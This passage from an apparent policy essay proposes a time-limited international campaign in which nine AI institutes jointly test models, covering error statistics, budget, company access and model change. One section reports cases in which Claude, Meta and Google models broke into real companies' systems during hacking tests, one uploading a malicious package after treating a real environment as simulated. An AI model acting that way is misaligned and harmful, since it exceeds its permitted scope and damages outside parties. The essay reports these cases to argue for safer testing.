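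Governments have not adopted any such treaty, and the proposals show that its drafters would have little evidence to work from. Most would regulate a model once its training used more than a certain number of computing operations. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. Better measurements of what models of different sizes can do would help to narrow that range. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues made a related argument in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, that an observatory is a necessary step before more serious regulation.

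A campaign would require less of governments than any of these bodies except perhaps the review panel. It would not license developers, stop anyone's work or build a laboratory. Its closing date would also limit the damage if it failed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite research on "zombie" organizations, which continue to exist after their best staff have left or their members have turned them into political tools. An 18-month campaign would be much less likely to linger in this way.

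If a test in the sixth month showed that a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, the campaign would have no power to act. Participants would therefore need to agree beforehand on whom to tell and how quickly, including when the model came from a rival country.

### An illustration with nine institutes

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the parts fit together. Nine institutes test six models, three of which have public weights. They share 200 tasks, half of them held out, and every institute runs each model on each task twice. They repeat the whole exercise in three waves, starting in months 1, 9 and 17. The campaign therefore makes

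9 × 6 × 200 × 2 × 3 = 64,800 attempts.

One institute could make the same number of attempts, but its average score would be less reliable. Suppose that scores from different institutes have a standard deviation, or typical spread, of *s*(institute), and that repeated runs at the same institute have a spread of *s*(run). If *L* institutes make *r* runs each, the variance of their average is

*V* = *s*²(institute) ÷ *L* + *s*²(run) ÷ (*Lr*),

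and the typical error is the square root of *V*.

Take a spread of 6 points between institutes and 3 points between runs. Nine runs at one institute give an error of

√(36 + 9 ÷ 9) ≈ 6.1 points.

One run at each of nine institutes uses about the same amount of computing and gives

√(36 ÷ 9 + 9 ÷ 9) ≈ 2.2 points.

Repeating a test at one institute averages out random variation between runs, but not the effects of that institute's software and habits. A spread of 6 points may be high for simple tests, since the three institutes' first scores in the Network's pilot had a spread of about 3.4 points on the mathematics problems and 4.7 on the reading test. Scores on agent tests probably vary more.

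Extra runs at each institute barely reduce the error. With nine institutes, the error is 2.12 points with two runs each and 2.08 with three. A second run is still worth having, because without it nobody could distinguish disagreement between institutes from chance variation between runs.

The formula assumes that the institutes make independent mistakes. A fault they all share stays the same size however many of them take part. If an error in the task files lowers every institute's score by 5 points, the total error in the illustration becomes

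√(25 + 4.5) ≈ 5.4 points,

and a hundred institutes could not bring it below 5. The choice of tasks also affects all nine institutes alike. With 200 tasks, it adds up to 3.5 points of uncertainty for a model that solves half of them.

A poor scaffold that every institute adopts is another shared fault, and close agreement between their scores would hide it. To catch this, each institute could also test one model with its own best methods, or two groups could independently write tasks for the same ability. Test-ban scientists made a similar check by measuring the same explosion from its shock wave and its seismic waves.

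The campaign would also need to measure the right thing. Scholefield and colleagues describe a suggestion by the researcher Righetti to start with the evidence that would persuade policymakers a model was dangerous, then design a test that could provide it. On this view, one good trial with human participants might be worth more than hundreds of extra test questions. The budget below does not include such a trial.

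| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 64,800 attempts of up to 50 million tokens, at $2 per million tokens | $6.5 million |
| Staff | 8 people at each institute for 18 months, at $250,000 a year each | $27 million |
| Tasks | Writing and checking 200 tasks, at $15,000 each | $3 million |
| Human marking | 5% of transcripts, one hour each, at $100 an hour | $0.3 million |
| Data host | Setting up the archive and running it for ten years | $4 million |
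| Total | | $40.8 million |

Staff account for about two-thirds of the total. The price of tokens is the least certain figure, and tripling it would add $13 million. The budget leaves out preparation, which took the IGY's organizers about five years. Even one year of preparation with the same staff would add $18 million.

If each government paid for its own institute, as in the IGY, only the tasks and the archive would need joint funding, at less than $1 million per country. The full cost would be about $4.5 million per country. Most governments could afford that, although some members might need help from richer ones.

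The data host would store the scores, settings and transcripts in an agreed format, and complete copies should go to at least two other countries. The host's funding would have to outlast the campaign, or the baseline could disappear soon after the institutes' staff move on. Some results would be too sensitive for this archive, particularly in biology and hacking, where Bucknall and colleagues expect rivals to find cooperation hard.

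### Access to the companies' models

Three of the six models in the illustration belong to companies that do not publish their weights, so institutes would need the companies' permission to test them. Chatham House doubts that voluntary promises of access will mean much without regulations to support them.

The prospects improved in September 2026, when leaders of several large AI companies called for outside organizations to place evaluators inside the companies. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that key companies had committed to giving evaluators access to their operations. On 18 September, more than 100 people, including Geoffrey Hinton and a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about the terms of that access.

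The signatories set five conditions. Evaluators should be independent of the company and keep editorial control. Each company should bring in several organizations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and access, and the company should be able to remove material before publication only for limited reasons, such as security or trade secrets, and within a limited time. Evaluators should be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. They should have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

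METR's agreement with OpenAI let the company approve the published report on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the agreement probably would not have met the condition on publication. Many of the signatories lead organizations that would do this kind of work, so they have an interest in good terms. Even so, an evaluator who can be sued or lose funding for an unwelcome finding is of little use to the public. The letter doesn't bind any company, although some testers have begun to use AEF-1, a standard with similar terms.

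The condition on access is the hardest for an international campaign to meet. Nine institutes can't all put staff inside every company, and an American developer is unlikely to give a Chinese official the same access as its most trusted employees. Ho and colleagues add that visitors might copy a model or learn enough about its design to build another.

Not all tests need that much access. Ho and colleagues think researchers can develop evaluations and probe safeguards through an API, the connection through which customers' software uses a model. Research on a model's internal workings may require the weights, but often not those of the latest model. A campaign could therefore have all nine institutes test closed models through the API. A small embedded team from one or two institutes that everyone accepted would check that the company was serving the agreed version and not keeping the held-out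 questions. The other institutes would have to rely on that team's report.

Some companies may prefer to do the testing themselves. A Google DeepMind paper suggested that internal teams are best placed to test capabilities. Gruetzemacher and colleagues object that international inspectors manage to examine secret nuclear facilities. But those inspectors work under legal agreements, whereas a campaign could only ask companies for access. It would have to offer them something in return, and the most useful offer might be that governments accept one joint test in place of several separate ones.

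### Models that change during the campaign

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score was falling about 13-fold a year. Over eighteen months that becomes

13^1.5 ≈ 47.

A result that cost $4,700 to obtain from a model in the first month of the campaign would cost about $100 in the last. Costs can fall much faster on a particular test. Epoch AI found that the cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

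An ability that only a well-funded group could afford at the start of the campaign might be available to almost anyone by the end, so the organizers should publish after each wave and add new models as they appear.

Researchers should also keep testing at least one old model with public weights, because a downloaded copy doesn't change. Suppose the strongest model scores 50% in the first wave, and a newer one scores 80% in the last. If the unchanged model's score rises from 30% to 36% over the same period, about 6 of the 30 points come from better testing and about 24 from progress in AI. This correction is rough, since better testing methods may help a strong model more than a weak one. Companies with closed models would have to promise to keep the tested versions available until the campaign ends.

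AI institutes could also adapt the IGY's alert system as a safeguard, running a short version of the common tests within two weeks of any major release without waiting for the next wave.

The rapid change in AI models also gives testers a reason to coordinate their timing that many ecologists lacked. If two institutes test "the latest models" six months apart, they are measuring different models.

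### Tests that reach real systems

Hacking tests could harm people outside the campaign. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reviewed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The testers had told the models that their environment was simulated, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

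CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report that Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. If companies with large security teams can make this mistake, a small government institute can too.

Spreading the tests over more institutes gives the mistake more chances to happen. If each institute has a 5% chance of at least one such failure during the campaign, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one institute has one is

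1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37%.

With three institutes it would be about 14%, but with two runs each, the error of the average score would rise from 2.1 points to 3.7. That increase seems acceptable for hacking tests, and all nine institutes could still run the safer tests.

Institutes that ran these tests would need computers with no physical route to the internet, and someone other than the test's designer should check this before every run. Telling the model that it is in a simulation is not enough. Participants would also need to agree on how to warn a victim in another country. If a Chinese model being tested by an American institute broke into a company in Shanghai, officials there might reasonably take it for an attack.

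### Whether existing institutes make a campaign unnecessary

By the time a campaign was ready, other groups might be doing most of its work. Government institutes already test some AI models before release, embedded evaluators may soon examine others, and two international panels review the evidence. Frazier cites the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars in the United States, as an example of how much a small permanent body can do. A core group of fewer than ten engineers and scientists designs and runs its tests on new car models under a published protocol, and regulators use the findings.

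American regulators and insurers trust that institute, but the United States and China have no AI tester they both trust. Embedded evaluators will mostly report on one company at a time, and the Network changed its models and most of its tests between exercises. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) noted that there had been little public discussion of how the various bodies could work together towards scientific agreement on AI's risks. More bodies have appeared since, but none has produced a common set of measurements over time.

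The objection is still serious, because the illustrative campaign would occupy 72 people who might otherwise be testing models before release. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that even their consortium could make coordination harder by adding another layer of communication. A campaign would do less harm if the Network's institutes ran it with their existing staff and invited outside partners. Those institutes would also build up the same baseline without a campaign if they agreed to repeat one common test every six months.

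A small trial would help settle how many institutes are worth involving. Three institutes could spend three months testing one model with public weights and one closed model under a common protocol. If the spread between institutes were 6 points, adding more institutes would greatly improve the results. If it were only 1 point, nine runs at a single institute would give an error of about 1.4 points, compared with 1.1 points for one run at each of nine institutes. That scientific gain would be too small to justify the effort, and the case for nine institutes would depend on whether their governments needed to see the results for themselves.
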